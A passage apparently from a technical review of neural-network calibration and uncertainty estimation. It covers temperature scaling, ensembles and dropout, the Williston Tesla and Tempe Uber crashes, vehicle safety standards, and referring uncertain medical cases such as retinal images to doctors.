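| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | ResNet, 152 layers | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| Film reviews, five grades | TreeLSTM, a language network | 6.71% | 2.56% |
| Reuters news articles | Three-layer text network | 0.85% | 0.91% |

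After scaling, the ResNet was better calibrated on CIFAR-100 than LeNet. Finding T took a fraction of a second, and on the image datasets the method generally matched or beat more elaborate ones. Because T is a single number, this suggests that most of the problem was the overall level of confidence. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2023) supports this reading. Its method sets T so that average confidence on the validation set equals accuracy, and it gave nearly the same results as ordinary temperature scaling. For a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, ECE fell from 14% to 2.6% with temperature scaling and to 2.2% with the new method. But a single number cannot fix a network that is too confident about some cases and too hesitant about others. For RepVGG-A2, another network in the paper, temperature scaling only reduced ECE from 5.3%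 to 4.6%.

The MCE results are less consistent. For the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, the MCE fell from 35.5% to 4.74%. For the five-grade film reviews it rose from 27.85% to 44.75%, although the ECE improved. Guo and colleagues warn that the MCE is very sensitive to the choice of bins and works poorly on small test sets. The film review test set had only 2,210 reviews, so a few answers in a sparsely filled bin may have caused the rise. Guo and colleagues still suggest the MCE for high-risk applications, but developers would need a much larger test set to rely on it.

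Temperature scaling became the usual correction. In *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024), Dabah and Tirer call it arguably the most common calibration technique. They fitted temperatures between 1.02 and 1.80 for six ResNet and DenseNet networks, so all six had been at least slightly overconfident. They also found that temperature scaling affects conformal prediction, which returns a list of classes that contains the right one with a probability the user chooses. Under one common version of the method, it lengthened the average list from 5.31 to 9.14 classes for a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 with a 90% target, but it also made the guarantee hold more evenly across classes. A doctor who relied on both outputs would get a more accurate probability but a longer list of candidate diagnoses.

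### The condition on the data

Before describing any correction, Guo and colleagues assume "that the training, validation, and test sets are drawn from the same distribution". The assumption is standard in machine learning, and fitting the temperature T depends on it because the validation examples are used to represent future cases. They do not discuss whether it holds in their driving and medical examples.

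Deployed systems often meet data unlike the data they were trained and validated on. A car's camera meets fog, roadworks and vehicles that were missing from its training set, and the other sensors matter most in these conditions. A hospital may buy a new scanner. A fitted temperature may not help in such cases, as the fish classifier from the previous section shows. It gave 73% confidence to a 50 cm fish and 99.99% to a 90 cm fish, although its training data stopped at 60 cm. If T = 2 fits the validation fish, confidence drops to 62% for the 50 cm fish but only to 98.9% for the 90 cm fish. A rule that refers predictions below 90% confidence to a human would still not refer the 90 cm fish.

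The assumption holds for part of each case. A pedestrian may be half hidden on a road like those in the training data, and a scan from the hospital that supplied the training images may be ambiguous. Calibrated confidence could support a handover in these situations. But the two cases read as though they covered anything a car or a diagnosis network might encounter, and the experiments tested each network only on data from the same source as its training data.

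### Ensembles and unfamiliar classes

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, a paper by Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell of DeepMind at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference, proposes a wider test of predictive uncertainty. It cites "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" for the claim that overconfident wrong predictions can be harmful or offensive.

Their method trains several networks on the same data, five by default, and averages their probabilities. Each network starts from different random weights and sees the examples in a different order. The developer can also train the networks on slightly altered inputs, chosen to make the penalty as large as possible. Averaging helps in the same way as it did with the two fish networks, which agreed inside the training range and disagreed outside it.

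On ImageNet, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues lowered the negative log likelihood from 0.959 to 0.809 by using five networks instead of one. The error rate also fell, from 22.2% to 19.1%. Negative log likelihood rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the gain came from better calibration.

To test uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs, they trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them letters. No answer could be right, so a good model would spread its probability over many classes. As they added networks, the ensemble's uncertainty about the letters rose much faster than that of Gal's dropout method, which still classified some letters as digits with near certainty. The networks' predictions agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. In similar experiments, they trained on house numbers and tested on objects, and trained on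 dogs and tested on photographs of other things.

They then mixed digits and letters and counted only the answers above a confidence threshold, assuming that a human or a simpler model would handle the rest. The dropout method had low accuracy even at high thresholds because it gave confident answers about letters. The ensembles did much better. This test is closer to the conditions in a car or a clinic than measuring ECE on familiar photographs, because it includes inputs that the system was never meant to answer. It is still an easy test, since most letters look quite unlike digits. An ensemble of five also has five times as many weights to store and run, which is a real drawback in a car.

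### The two cases become a standard opening

Later papers on calibration often begin with the same two examples, medical diagnosis and autonomous driving. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), from a Google group led by Minderer, adds weather forecasting and explains that a physician should review the images on which a model has low confidence. Dabah and Tirer (2024) list the two alongside the detection of security threats, as applications "where human lives are at risk". *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), by Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, adds financial decisions.

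The three papers show that the opening lasted, but they are too few to show how common it is. The first two groups experimented on general photographs, as Guo and colleagues mostly had. Hekler and colleagues also used X-rays, ultrasound images, photographs of skin and scans of the retina. None of the three papers measured whether a car braked in time or whether a doctor caught more errors.

Later accounts simplified the finding. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) credits Guo and colleagues with establishing that modern high-accuracy networks are systematically overconfident, although by then there was good evidence that some accurate networks are not.

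### Newer networks

Minderer and colleagues measured the calibration of 180 image classifiers from 16 families. The most accurate on ImageNet included the Vision Transformer and the MLP-Mixer, which do not use convolutions, the small sliding filters on which ResNets depend. Both were also better calibrated than older networks, even after temperature scaling. The researchers concluded that there is no general trend for newer or more accurate networks to be poorly calibrated.

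Minderer and colleagues found that within most families the larger networks were slightly worse calibrated, as Guo and colleagues would have expected, but also more accurate. At any given accuracy, Vision Transformers were better calibrated than BiT, a family of ResNets. The amount of pretraining data made almost no difference. One BiT network had an ECE of about 0.018 after temperature scaling whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million. Minderer and colleagues suspected that the architecture affected calibration, but could not say which part of it was responsible.

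They also found that the ECE can mislead. After temperature scaling, the ECE of BiT networks either rose or fell as the error rate increased, depending on the number of bins. Using more bins leaves fewer answers in each, and the resulting noise adds to the ECE, especially for less accurate networks. A difference of a percentage point between two networks may therefore come from the binning, but the gap between LeNet and the 110-layer ResNet is far too large to be explained that way.

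Minderer and colleagues then asked which of two networks a clinic should choose if one is more accurate and the other better calibrated. They compared two BiT networks in a simulated task where the system could abstain for a fixed penalty. One had an error rate 8 percentage points lower, and the other had an ECE 0.9 points lower. The more accurate network had a lower overall penalty at every abstention rate up to 70%, and the result was the same for the other model families. This result follows partly from the design of the comparison, because when both systems must abstain on the same share of cases, only the order of their confidence scores matters and good calibration gives no advantage. Calibration would matter more if the clinic set a fixed confidence threshold of, say, 0.9.

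The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) concluded that researchers did not agree about the calibration of modern networks. Two years later, Hekler and colleagues reported a different pattern, in which three newer designs (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) were underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021. The Vision Transformer was well calibrated in both studies, so the studies differ mainly on whether calibration keeps improving as designs become more accurate.

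Hekler and colleagues suggest that underconfidence may be preferable in medicine, where caution is often welcome. But if a network reports 85% confidence in diagnoses that are right 95% of the time, a clinic that refers every diagnosis below 90% to its doctors will refer all of these, leaving the doctors less time for the cases that need them.

Models that match images to written descriptions show the same tendency in some uses. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes the probabilities computed from the raw similarity scores of two such models, CLIP and SigLIP, as nearly uniform, and corrects them with a fitted temperature. Minderer and colleagues had found CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy, and the difference may be due to the 2026 paper's use of raw similarities.

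The ranking of network designs by calibration changed on medical images. In all four medical datasets that Hekler and colleagues used, convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformer-based ones, regardless of generation. These datasets are much smaller than ImageNet, some with only about 800 images, and have few classes, which vary greatly in size. A hospital that chose a network for its calibration on ImageNet could therefore pick one that is less well calibrated on medical images than an alternative.

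Medical labels raise a further difficulty because the usual calibration methods assume that each validation example has a single correct label, as *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* notes. Suppose ten radiologists read each of many scans, split seven to three every time, and the dataset records only the majority view. A network that always matched the majority with 100% confidence would be perfectly calibrated when measured against those labels, even though three of the ten radiologists disagreed with each diagnosis.

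## 2016 onward: Fallbacks in self-driving cars

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S ran under the side of a truck's trailer near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. He was using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but relies on the driver to watch the road. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer's white side against a bright sky (quoted in The Next Web, 2016).

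The crash became a standard example of why a car should estimate its own uncertainty. Gal had used it in his 2016 thesis. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) went further, claiming that if the software had been able to assign high uncertainty to its mistake, it might have made a better decision and would "likely avoid disaster". This holds only if the trailer would have produced high uncertainty and the car or its driver could have used that signal in time.

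### What the crash investigators found

Two US agencies examined the crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets vehicle safety standards, looked for a defect, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looked for the cause. *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (NTSB, 2017) attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting the car driver disengage from driving for long periods. *Automatic vehicle control systems* (NHTSA, 2017) reported no defect. Neither agency blamed the crash on a camera mistaking the trailer for sky. Kendall and Gal cite the NHTSA inquiry for that explanation, but NHTSA did not mention the brightness of the sky.

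The agencies described Tesla's emergency braking as designed to prevent rear-end collisions, not to handle crossing traffic. Its camera software classified vehicles using a large set of images of their rears, and the car normally braked only if the camera and the radar agreed on a target. NHTSA noted that the side of a trailer would not be a "true" target in the camera's dataset, and that the radar was meant to detect vehicles travelling in the same direction as the car. The agency surveyed a dozen manufacturers, and none said that its 2016 models could brake for crossing traffic. On a test track, neither a Tesla nor a Mercedes responded effectively to a target that crossed its path.

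According to the NTSB, the car could brake for an object in its path that the camera detected but could not classify as a vehicle, if the radar detected it too. This simple fallback did not operate because the system never detected the truck, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object.

It is therefore unclear what a confidence score would have shown. A detector that looks for the rears of vehicles should give a low score to an empty road, and it may give an equally low score to the side of a trailer. A low score then means that there is nothing to brake for. To help, a separate measure of uncertainty would have had to be higher for the trailer than for the sky around it. Nobody can check this by running the crash images through a better network, because the images that investigators recovered from the car came from an earlier, unrelated event. The NTSB's list of recorded values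 includes speed, steering angle and the distance to the vehicle ahead, but no confidence score. The investigations neither confirm nor refute Kendall and Gal's conjecture.

A car that braked whenever it was unsure would also be dangerous. NHTSA explained that manufacturers design these classifiers to avoid braking for false targets. A rule that wrongly triggered the brakes in one second out of every 10,000 would do so about once every three hours of driving. The threshold for "uncertain" has to be high enough to prevent this but low enough that the car still brakes for the trailer.

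### Two kinds of doubt about a road scene

Kendall and Gal built a network that estimates aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty together. An overexposed image or an object too far away to see clearly should raise aleatoric uncertainty, which more training data would not remove. If the training data includes no side views of trailers, the network should have high epistemic uncertainty when a trailer appears side-on, even in perfect light.

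The network learns aleatoric uncertainty while it learns its main task. To estimate the distance to each point in a photograph, for example, it outputs both an estimate ŷ and a variance σ², which is its estimate of how noisy that point is. If y is the true distance, training minimises

(y − ŷ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ².

If an estimate is wrong by 2 metres, the penalty is 2 when the predicted variance σ² is 1, about 1.19 when it is 4, and about 1.51 when it is 16. The penalty is lowest when the variance matches the squared error, so the network learns to predict high variances where its errors tend to be large, without anyone labelling the uncertainty. Kendall and Gal's experiments used a version based on the absolute error, which usually worked better.

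For epistemic uncertainty they used the dropout method from Gal's thesis, known as Monte Carlo dropout. Over T runs of the same input, the total variance is approximately

[(1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ² − ((1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ)²] + (1/T) Σₜ σ̂ₜ².

The part in square brackets measures how much the runs' predictions differ, which is the epistemic uncertainty. The last term is the average noise the runs predict, which is the aleatoric uncertainty. If three runs put an object at 18, 20 and 22 metres, each with a noise variance of 1, the total is 2.7 + 1 = 3.7. If they put it at 10, 20 and 30 metres, the total is 66.7 + 1 = 67.7. The average distance is 20 metres both times, but a cautious car should treat the second object very differently.

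Kendall and Gal tested whether the two measures behave as the theory predicts. One network estimated distances in Make3D, a set of outdoor scenes, and another labelled the parts of street scenes in CamVid, which has 367 training images. They trained the networks on all or part of each set and tested them on familiar images or on NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes. The table gives average uncertainties. The units differ by task, so the numbers are comparable only within a task.

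| Task | Training images | Test images | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | A quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Distance | All of Make3D | Make3D | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Distance | All of Make3D | Indoor scenes | 0.461 | 4.87 |
| Labelling | A quarter of CamVid | CamVid | 0.106 | 1.96 |
| Labelling | All of CamVid | CamVid | 0.111 | 1.36 |
| Labelling | All of CamVid | Indoor scenes | 0.264 | 11.8 |

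Epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew and rose on indoor scenes, almost ninefold in the labelling task. Kendall and Gal concluded that safety-critical systems need epistemic uncertainty to detect situations not covered by their training data. They also wrote that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar data. This was true in the distance task, but in the labelling task aleatoric uncertainty more than doubled.

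The distance results also show why a developer can't choose one threshold for all networks. The fully trained network had an epistemic uncertainty of 4.87 on indoor scenes, which it had not been trained on, while the network trained on a quarter of the data had 7.73 on the outdoor scenes it was trained for. An alarm set at 6 would have gone off for the second network's familiar scenes but missed the first network's unfamiliar ones. The tests also don't show how the method would respond to a much smaller change than going from a street to the inside of a house, such as a trailer across an ordinary road.

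Kendall and Gal also reported that modelling either kind of uncertainty improved calibration on test images from the same source as the training images. On these images, the two uncertainty measures ranked pixels in much the same way, so the advantage of epistemic uncertainty appeared only on unfamiliar data, where they did not report calibration.

Speed was a further obstacle. Kendall and Gal's network took 150 milliseconds to process one image, and 50 dropout runs often made it about 50 times slower, or roughly 7.5 seconds an image. The NTSB calculated that the two drivers at Williston could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. A car that needed 7.5 seconds to assess its first view of the truck would have had less than 3 seconds left to stop from 74 mph. Kendall and Gal wrote that real-time tools could have averted the disaster, but left developing a real-time method to future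 research.

### Passing probabilities along the pipeline

Even a fast and accurate estimate of uncertainty is useless unless other parts of the car use it. *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017) described how they could, dividing the software into three stages. Perception identifies objects and estimates where they and the car are, prediction anticipates how the objects will move, and decision chooses a route and controls the car. An error in perception can pass through the other two stages, and components that each work acceptably on their own can together cause a crash.

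Their main objection was to hard labels, where one stage passes on only its best guess. In their hypothetical example, a self-driving car approaches a junction where an oncoming car is about to turn left across its path. The perception stage detects the oncoming car but misses that it is in the turning lane and signalling. If it passes on only the label "not turning", the prediction stage predicts that the car will go straight, and the two cars collide. Passing on probabilities instead would let the later stages allow for the chance that the car will turn.

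Suppose the perception stage gives a 40% chance that the oncoming car is in the turning lane. Cars in that lane turn 90% of the time, and other cars turn 2% of the time. If the perception stage outputs only its best guess, "not in the turning lane", the estimated chance of a turn is 2%. If it outputs the 40% probability, the estimate is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.02, or about 37%. A self-driving car that slows down whenever the estimate exceeds 10% would slow down only in the second case.

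The benefit depends on the 40% being roughly right. If an overconfident network put the chance at 1%, the result would be about 3% and the car would drive on. McAllister and colleagues wrote that each component's probabilities must reflect the true uncertainty, and they recommended calibration plots as one of the measures developers should use. Guo and colleagues' car is a smaller version of the same design. Calibration matters in both because the software calculates with the probabilities.

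McAllister and colleagues also proposed handing control to the passenger as a fallback, with an alarm that sounds when the car does not know what to do. They said little about whether the passenger could take over in time. By their estimate, a car travelling at 30 metres per second with laser sensors that reach about 100 metres can sense no more than 3.3 seconds ahead.

The paper reports no experiment on the junction example. It acknowledges that approximate methods such as dropout can underestimate uncertainty, and that a model can rest on wrong assumptions from the start. Its authors knew of no work on how the prediction stage should handle uncertain inputs, and passing many samples from stage to stage might be too slow for a moving car. They also noted that caution has drawbacks, since a car designed only to avoid collisions would never move.

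They also asked whether an improvement in one component, by whatever measure its developers use, corresponds to better driving. This question applies to the whole calibration literature. A lower calibration error in the camera software does not necessarily mean fewer crashes, because the error could decrease for clouds and trees but stay the same for pedestrians.

### Testing fallback rules in simulation

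Two groups soon tested uncertainty on driving. Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, studied a network that turns a camera image directly into a steering angle. They used 24,496 images from a driving simulator, with the car travelling at around 15 mph, and held out a random fifth for testing. One version of the network predicted the angle as a number, and the other chose among 200 intervals of a quarter of a degree each. They ran the network 128 times on each image with dropout on. Because the network was small, an ordinary desktop computer could process the simulator's six images a second, which partly answers the speed problem that Kendall and Gal had left open.

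For the second version, they compared three measures of uncertainty: variation ratio, predictive entropy and mutual information. The last two also appear in Gal's thesis. The variation ratio is the share of runs that disagree with the most common answer, so if 96 of 128 runs choose the same interval, it is 0.25. They tested whether each measure was higher when the steering angle was wrong, and whether it rose before a crash. To judge the steering angle, they drew the predicted direction on 200 test images as a straight line covering about three seconds of travel, and marked an image "unsafe" if the line left the road.

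Michelmore and colleagues reported significant changes in mutual information up to five seconds before crashes, and called the results preliminary. This is more direct evidence for a fallback than anything in the 2017 papers, because it connects the signal to crashes, though only of a simulated car. It is still evidence about error detection, not calibration, since a signal can rise before a crash without giving the right probability of one. An engineer would also need to know how often the signal rises when no crash follows. At 15 mph a car covers about 33 metres in five seconds, and the simulator's roads were much simpler than a highway with trucks turning across it.

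Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, built the cautious behaviour into the choice of action. They worked at MIT on vehicles that drive among pedestrians, such as a campus shuttle. A network trained only with cooperative pedestrians might assume that every pedestrian will step aside, and drive on with confidence towards one who won't. Their system used five networks trained on different but overlapping samples of experience, and ran each one 20 times with dropout on. This gave 100 estimates of the chance of a collision for each of 11 possible headings. The system then chose the heading with the lowest cost:

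cost = 200 × (variance of the estimates) + 25 × (average estimate) + 2 × (time to the goal).

Suppose the direct route past a strange pedestrian has an average collision estimate of 0.1 with a variance of 0.04, and takes 5 seconds. A detour has an average of 0.05 with a variance of 0.001, and takes 7 seconds. The vehicle picks the route with the lowest weighted sum of variance, average collision estimate and time. The sum is 8 + 2.5 + 10 = 20.5 for the direct route and 0.2 + 1.25 + 14 = 15.45 for the detour, so the vehicle takes the detour. Without the variance term, the sums would be 12.5 and 15.25, and it would take the direct route. The weight on the variance started at −50,000 so that the system would explore unfamiliar situations early in training, and rose to 200 by the end.

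This design avoids a sharp switch between normal driving and a backup system, which Lütjens and colleagues thought could make a vehicle behave abruptly and unpredictably. As a fallback, they had the vehicle steer away from the uncertain area rather than simply slow down, because stopping is not always safe, for instance on a highway.

Lütjens and colleagues tested the system on conditions absent from its training, including noisy position readings, observations that went missing 20% of the time, and the complete loss of position or velocity data. They reported that it collided less often than a system that ignored uncertainty. Each decision took 32 milliseconds on average on a modest computer. The training simulation contained one vehicle and one moving obstacle, so it was much simpler than a busy campus. The researchers noted that dropout alone had been overconfident on new observations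 in earlier work, and they combined it with several networks to detect such observations.

### Handing control to an inattentive driver

Unlike Lütjens and colleagues' vehicle, the cars on sale at the time had a driver. Whether an uncertain car can usefully hand control to its driver depends partly on what the driver is doing. Before the Williston crash, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and the system detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds. He last touched the controls almost two minutes before the crash, to set the cruising speed to 74 mph. The NTSB found no evidence that he braked or steered to avoid the truck, although he could have seen it for several seconds. Citing research from the 1990s onwards, it said that people are poor at monitoring automation and at tasks that require passive vigilance.

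The same records give some support for an alarm. During the trip the car showed seven visual warnings to hold the wheel, and six were followed by a chime. None led to the second, louder chime, which according to NHTSA came ten seconds after the first, so the driver apparently touched the wheel within ten seconds each time. An alarm about the road ahead might have got his attention if it had sounded early enough. But recognising a truck and braking is much harder than touching a wheel, and he had little more than ten seconds to do it.

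NHTSA analysed crashes during or just after the use of Autopilot and found that most developed in under three or four seconds. A warning five seconds before a crash, like the one in Michelmore's simulator, would be valuable in such cases, but only if the danger were visible that early. When another car suddenly cuts in, the system's uncertainty has no reason to rise until that car moves.

After the crash, Tesla shortened the time before its hands-off warnings and disabled automated steering for an hour for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. The NTSB still considered touching the wheel a poor measure of attention, since a driver can do it without looking at the road, and asked manufacturers for better ways to detect inattention. After a later investigation, NHTSA concluded that in certain circumstances Autopilot's controls and warnings were insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision.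 By then, Tesla had recalled all vehicles equipped with Autopilot.

### Changing classifications in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. In this case the records do show that the system was uncertain about what it had detected. The NTSB found in its 2019 report that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from roughly 100 metres away. Its software then classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier movements when predicting her path, so it kept losing the evidence that she was crossing the road.

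This is close to the failure that McAllister and colleagues had described a year earlier, in which one stage passes on its best guess and the next stage uses it as if it were certain. If the software had passed along several possible identities together with her movement, it could have determined that something was heading into the car's lane without identifying it. The changing labels were a sign of doubt, but the developers had not programmed the car to slow down in response.

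Better calibrated confidence in the labels would have helped only if the software had used it, and it was not the only possible remedy. A rule to slow down for any object that might enter the lane would not have required identifying the object. Uber's engineers had instead added a one-second delay before emergency braking to prevent the car from reacting to false alarms. The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, and the delay used up most of the remaining time. The human fallback also failed, because the operator had repeatedly looked at her phone during the trip and looked up only about a second before the collision.

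### What safety standards ask for

After the Williston crash, the NTSB's main technical recommendation was that manufacturers restrict systems like Tesla's to the conditions they were designed for, which engineers call the operational design domain. Tesla's manual told drivers to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car allowed it elsewhere, including on the road where the driver died. A car can check its location against a map without estimating its own uncertainty. Enforcing the restriction would have prevented this crash, but it would not help with an unfamiliar object on a permitted road.

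Newer standards deal more directly with systems that work as designed and are still dangerous. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that come from the limits of a system's intended function rather than from a fault. The braking system at Williston fits this description well. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and includes hazards that arise when an AI component's output is inadequate, such as a confident wrong label for an unfamiliar object.

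UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous vehicles, calls for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a particular use. It does not prescribe technologies or set pass marks for performance, so a developer that relies on low confidence to trigger a fallback must justify doing so. Low calibration error on ordinary road images would be weak evidence. For a trailer across the road, the developer would need to show how often confidence fell below the threshold in tests with crossing trailers, how many seconds then remained before impact, and how often the same threshold made the car brake on a clear road.

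## 2012 onward: Passing doubtful medical cases to doctors

Deferring to a human suits medicine better than driving, because most scans can wait for a doctor, while a driver who is handed control of a car may have only seconds to react. Guo and colleagues used diagnosis as one of their two examples of why networks should be calibrated, but the medical article they cited does not propose passing doubtful cases to anyone.

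*Calibrating predictive model estimates to support personalized medicine* (Jiang, Osl and colleagues, 2011, printed 2012) dealt with risk calculators, such as those that estimate a patient's chance of developing heart disease. Doctors may prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs to patients with a high estimated risk, or refer a woman who is likely to develop breast cancer to a trial of preventive treatment, so a wrong estimate may lead to the wrong treatment. The doctor makes every decision, and low confidence does not change how a case is handled.

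Jiang and colleagues proposed a way to correct such estimates using past patients. Suppose a model gives a patient an 18% risk, with a 95% confidence interval from 10% to 26%. Their method finds all the past patients whose estimates fell within that interval. If 12% of them developed the disease, the new patient's estimate becomes 12%. They tested the method on 8,668 hospital discharges, using a model that predicted mistakes in following up laboratory results. Over 100 random splits of the data, the corrected estimates passed a standard statistical test of calibration 65 times, compared with 46 for the uncorrected model and 48 for Platt scaling, the method that Guo and colleagues later adapted. The AUROC was about 0.71 in each case, so the correction barely affected how well the estimates ranked patients. They called the connection to personalised medicine "still tentative".

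Their article supports the view that doctors need accurate probabilities. A later medical article, *Calibration*, agrees that calibration matters most when estimates support decisions, and notes that researchers check it far less often than ranking. The idea that cases with low probabilities should go to a doctor comes from other sources and needs a separate argument.

### When a handover is worth its cost

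Chow's rule weighs the loss from a rejection against the loss from a mistake. In a clinic, a rejection takes the doctor's time and exposes the patient to the doctor's mistakes. Let E be the loss from a wrong diagnosis, R the loss from a review, h the doctor's error rate and p the probability that the system's diagnosis is right.

Average cost if the system keeps the case: (1 − p) × E

Average cost if a doctor takes it: R + h × E

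The handover is cheaper when (1 − p) × E is greater than R + h × E. Dividing by E and rearranging gives the rule:

defer when p < 1 − h − R/E.

If a wrong diagnosis is counted as 50 times as bad as a review (E = 50, R = 1) and the doctor never errs, the threshold is 1 − 0 − 0.02 = 0.98. If the doctor errs in 3% of cases, the threshold falls to 0.95, because consulting a less reliable doctor is worthwhile in fewer cases.

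Miscalibration causes harm when it puts a case on the wrong side of the threshold. If the system reports 0.99 confidence in diagnoses that are right only 95% of the time, it keeps those cases, with an expected loss of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 each, compared with 1 for a review by a doctor who never errs. Over 1,000 such patients, it makes 50 wrong diagnoses that the doctor would have caught. Underconfidence wastes the doctor's time. If diagnoses at 0.97 are right 99.5% of the time, each review adds a loss of 1 to prevent an expected loss of 0.25.

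Other gaps between confidence and accuracy do no harm. Diagnoses with a stated confidence of 0.90 that are right 80% of the time go to the doctor anyway, since both numbers are below 0.98. Yet ECE counts this gap as 0.10 and the harmful one at 0.99 as 0.04. A developer could lower the ECE a lot by closing the harmless gap without preventing any wrong diagnoses.

The rule also treats all mistakes as equally bad, although missing a disease is usually worse than raising a false alarm. Suppose the penalty is 50 for a missed disease, 5 for a false alarm and 1 for a review by a perfect doctor. If q is the probability of disease, the average penalty is 50q for answering "healthy" and 5(1 − q) for answering "diseased". A review has a lower penalty than either answer when q is between 0.02 and 0.80. The system then needs two thresholds, and its probabilities must be accurate near both.

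### Referring uncertain retinal images

Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, tested referral on a large set of images for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes that can lead to blindness if it is not caught in time. Their main data came from a public Kaggle competition, with 35,126 retinal images for training and 53,576 for testing. Clinicians had graded each image from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced stage), and about 73% had grade 0. Leibig and colleagues trained one network to detect any disease and another to detect disease beyond the mild stage, using 80% of the training images and keeping the rest for validation.

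The study used Gal's dropout method to measure uncertainty, taking the average probability of disease over repeated runs as the prediction and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. The network wrongly classified one image as diseased, with an average of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.27. The calculation took about 200 milliseconds per image, which is fast enough for a clinic.

Leibig and colleagues then sorted the test images by uncertainty, set aside the most uncertain ones as if referring them to a doctor, and measured performance on the rest. For detecting any disease, referring 20% of the images raised accuracy on the remainder from about 87% to at least 90%. They reported fuller results as AUROC, which here measures how well the model ranks diseased images above healthy ones.

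| Test images | Disease to detect | None referred | 10% referred | 20% referred | 30% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Any | 0.889 | 0.898 | 0.908 | 0.918 |
| Kaggle | Beyond mild | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| Messidor | Any | 0.936 | 0.948 | 0.956 | 0.968 |
| Messidor | Beyond mild | 0.955 | 0.965 | 0.973 | 0.978 |

Referral also helped on Messidor, a separate public collection of 1,200 retinal images that Leibig and colleagues had not used in training. This suggests that the uncertainty measure works beyond the source of the training images. But Messidor was an easier test, as the networks did better on it than on the Kaggle images and their average uncertainty was lower. On Messidor they met the UK's screening standards without referring anyone, including the health service's requirement to detect 85% of patients with sight-threatening disease and clear 80% of those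 without it. On the Kaggle images they had to refer between 0 and 30%, depending on the standard, the task and the network.

The accuracy figures also imply that referral missed more than half of the network's errors. The network misclassified about 13 of every 100 Kaggle images. After it referred 20, it was still wrong on about 8 of the remaining 80. It had therefore misclassified roughly 5 of the 20 referred images, about twice as many as in a random selection of 20.

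Leibig and colleagues also ranked the images by softmax uncertainty from a single run with dropout off. For detecting any disease, referring up to about 30% of the images this way gave a lower AUROC than referring images at random. They concluded that the softmax probabilities were miscalibrated. But the test depends only on the order of the scores, and temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended the same year for miscalibrated networks, doesn't change that order. A recalibrated network would therefore have referred the same images to doctors.

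The dropout measure's referrals made some medical sense. The most uncertain images came mostly from the grades on either side of the line between healthy and diseased. Images from patients with one healthy and one diseased eye, who should see a doctor anyway, were also more common among the referrals. At one threshold, they made up nearly 20% of the referred images and about 8% of the others.

The uncertainty measure was less useful for detecting unfamiliar images. Leibig and colleagues gave the networks 49,101 photographs from ImageNet, none of them of a retina. Uncertainty tended to be higher for these than for the Kaggle images, but the values overlapped because the networks were also uncertain about many retinal images. The photographs could be clearly distinguished by a separate component that learnt what the network's internal features look like for retinal images and measured how far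 a new image's features departed from them.

No doctor examined the referred images in this experiment, so it measured the network's performance on the cases it kept, not the clinic's overall performance. If doctors got 3% of the 20 referred images wrong, the total for 100 images would fall from 13 errors to about 9. If they got 25% wrong, it would stay at 13. A 25% error rate is high for a specialist, but the referred images are the difficult ones, and doctors may find many of them difficult too.

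### Learning to defer

The deferral rule treats the doctor's error rate h as a single number, but doctors are better at some cases than others, so the threshold should vary by case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, called the resulting approach learning to defer. Their example is a system that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, and is often wrong about melanomas without pigment. An ordinary reject option would pass such cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the system should answer despite its uncertainty.

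With the costs used before (E = 50, R = 1) and some invented accuracies, the rule gives the following results.

| Lesion | System right | Doctor right | Threshold | Cost if system keeps it | Cost if doctor takes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without pigment | 70% | 60% | 0.58 | 15 | 21 |
| Ordinary | 96% | 99% | 0.97 | 2 | 1.5 |

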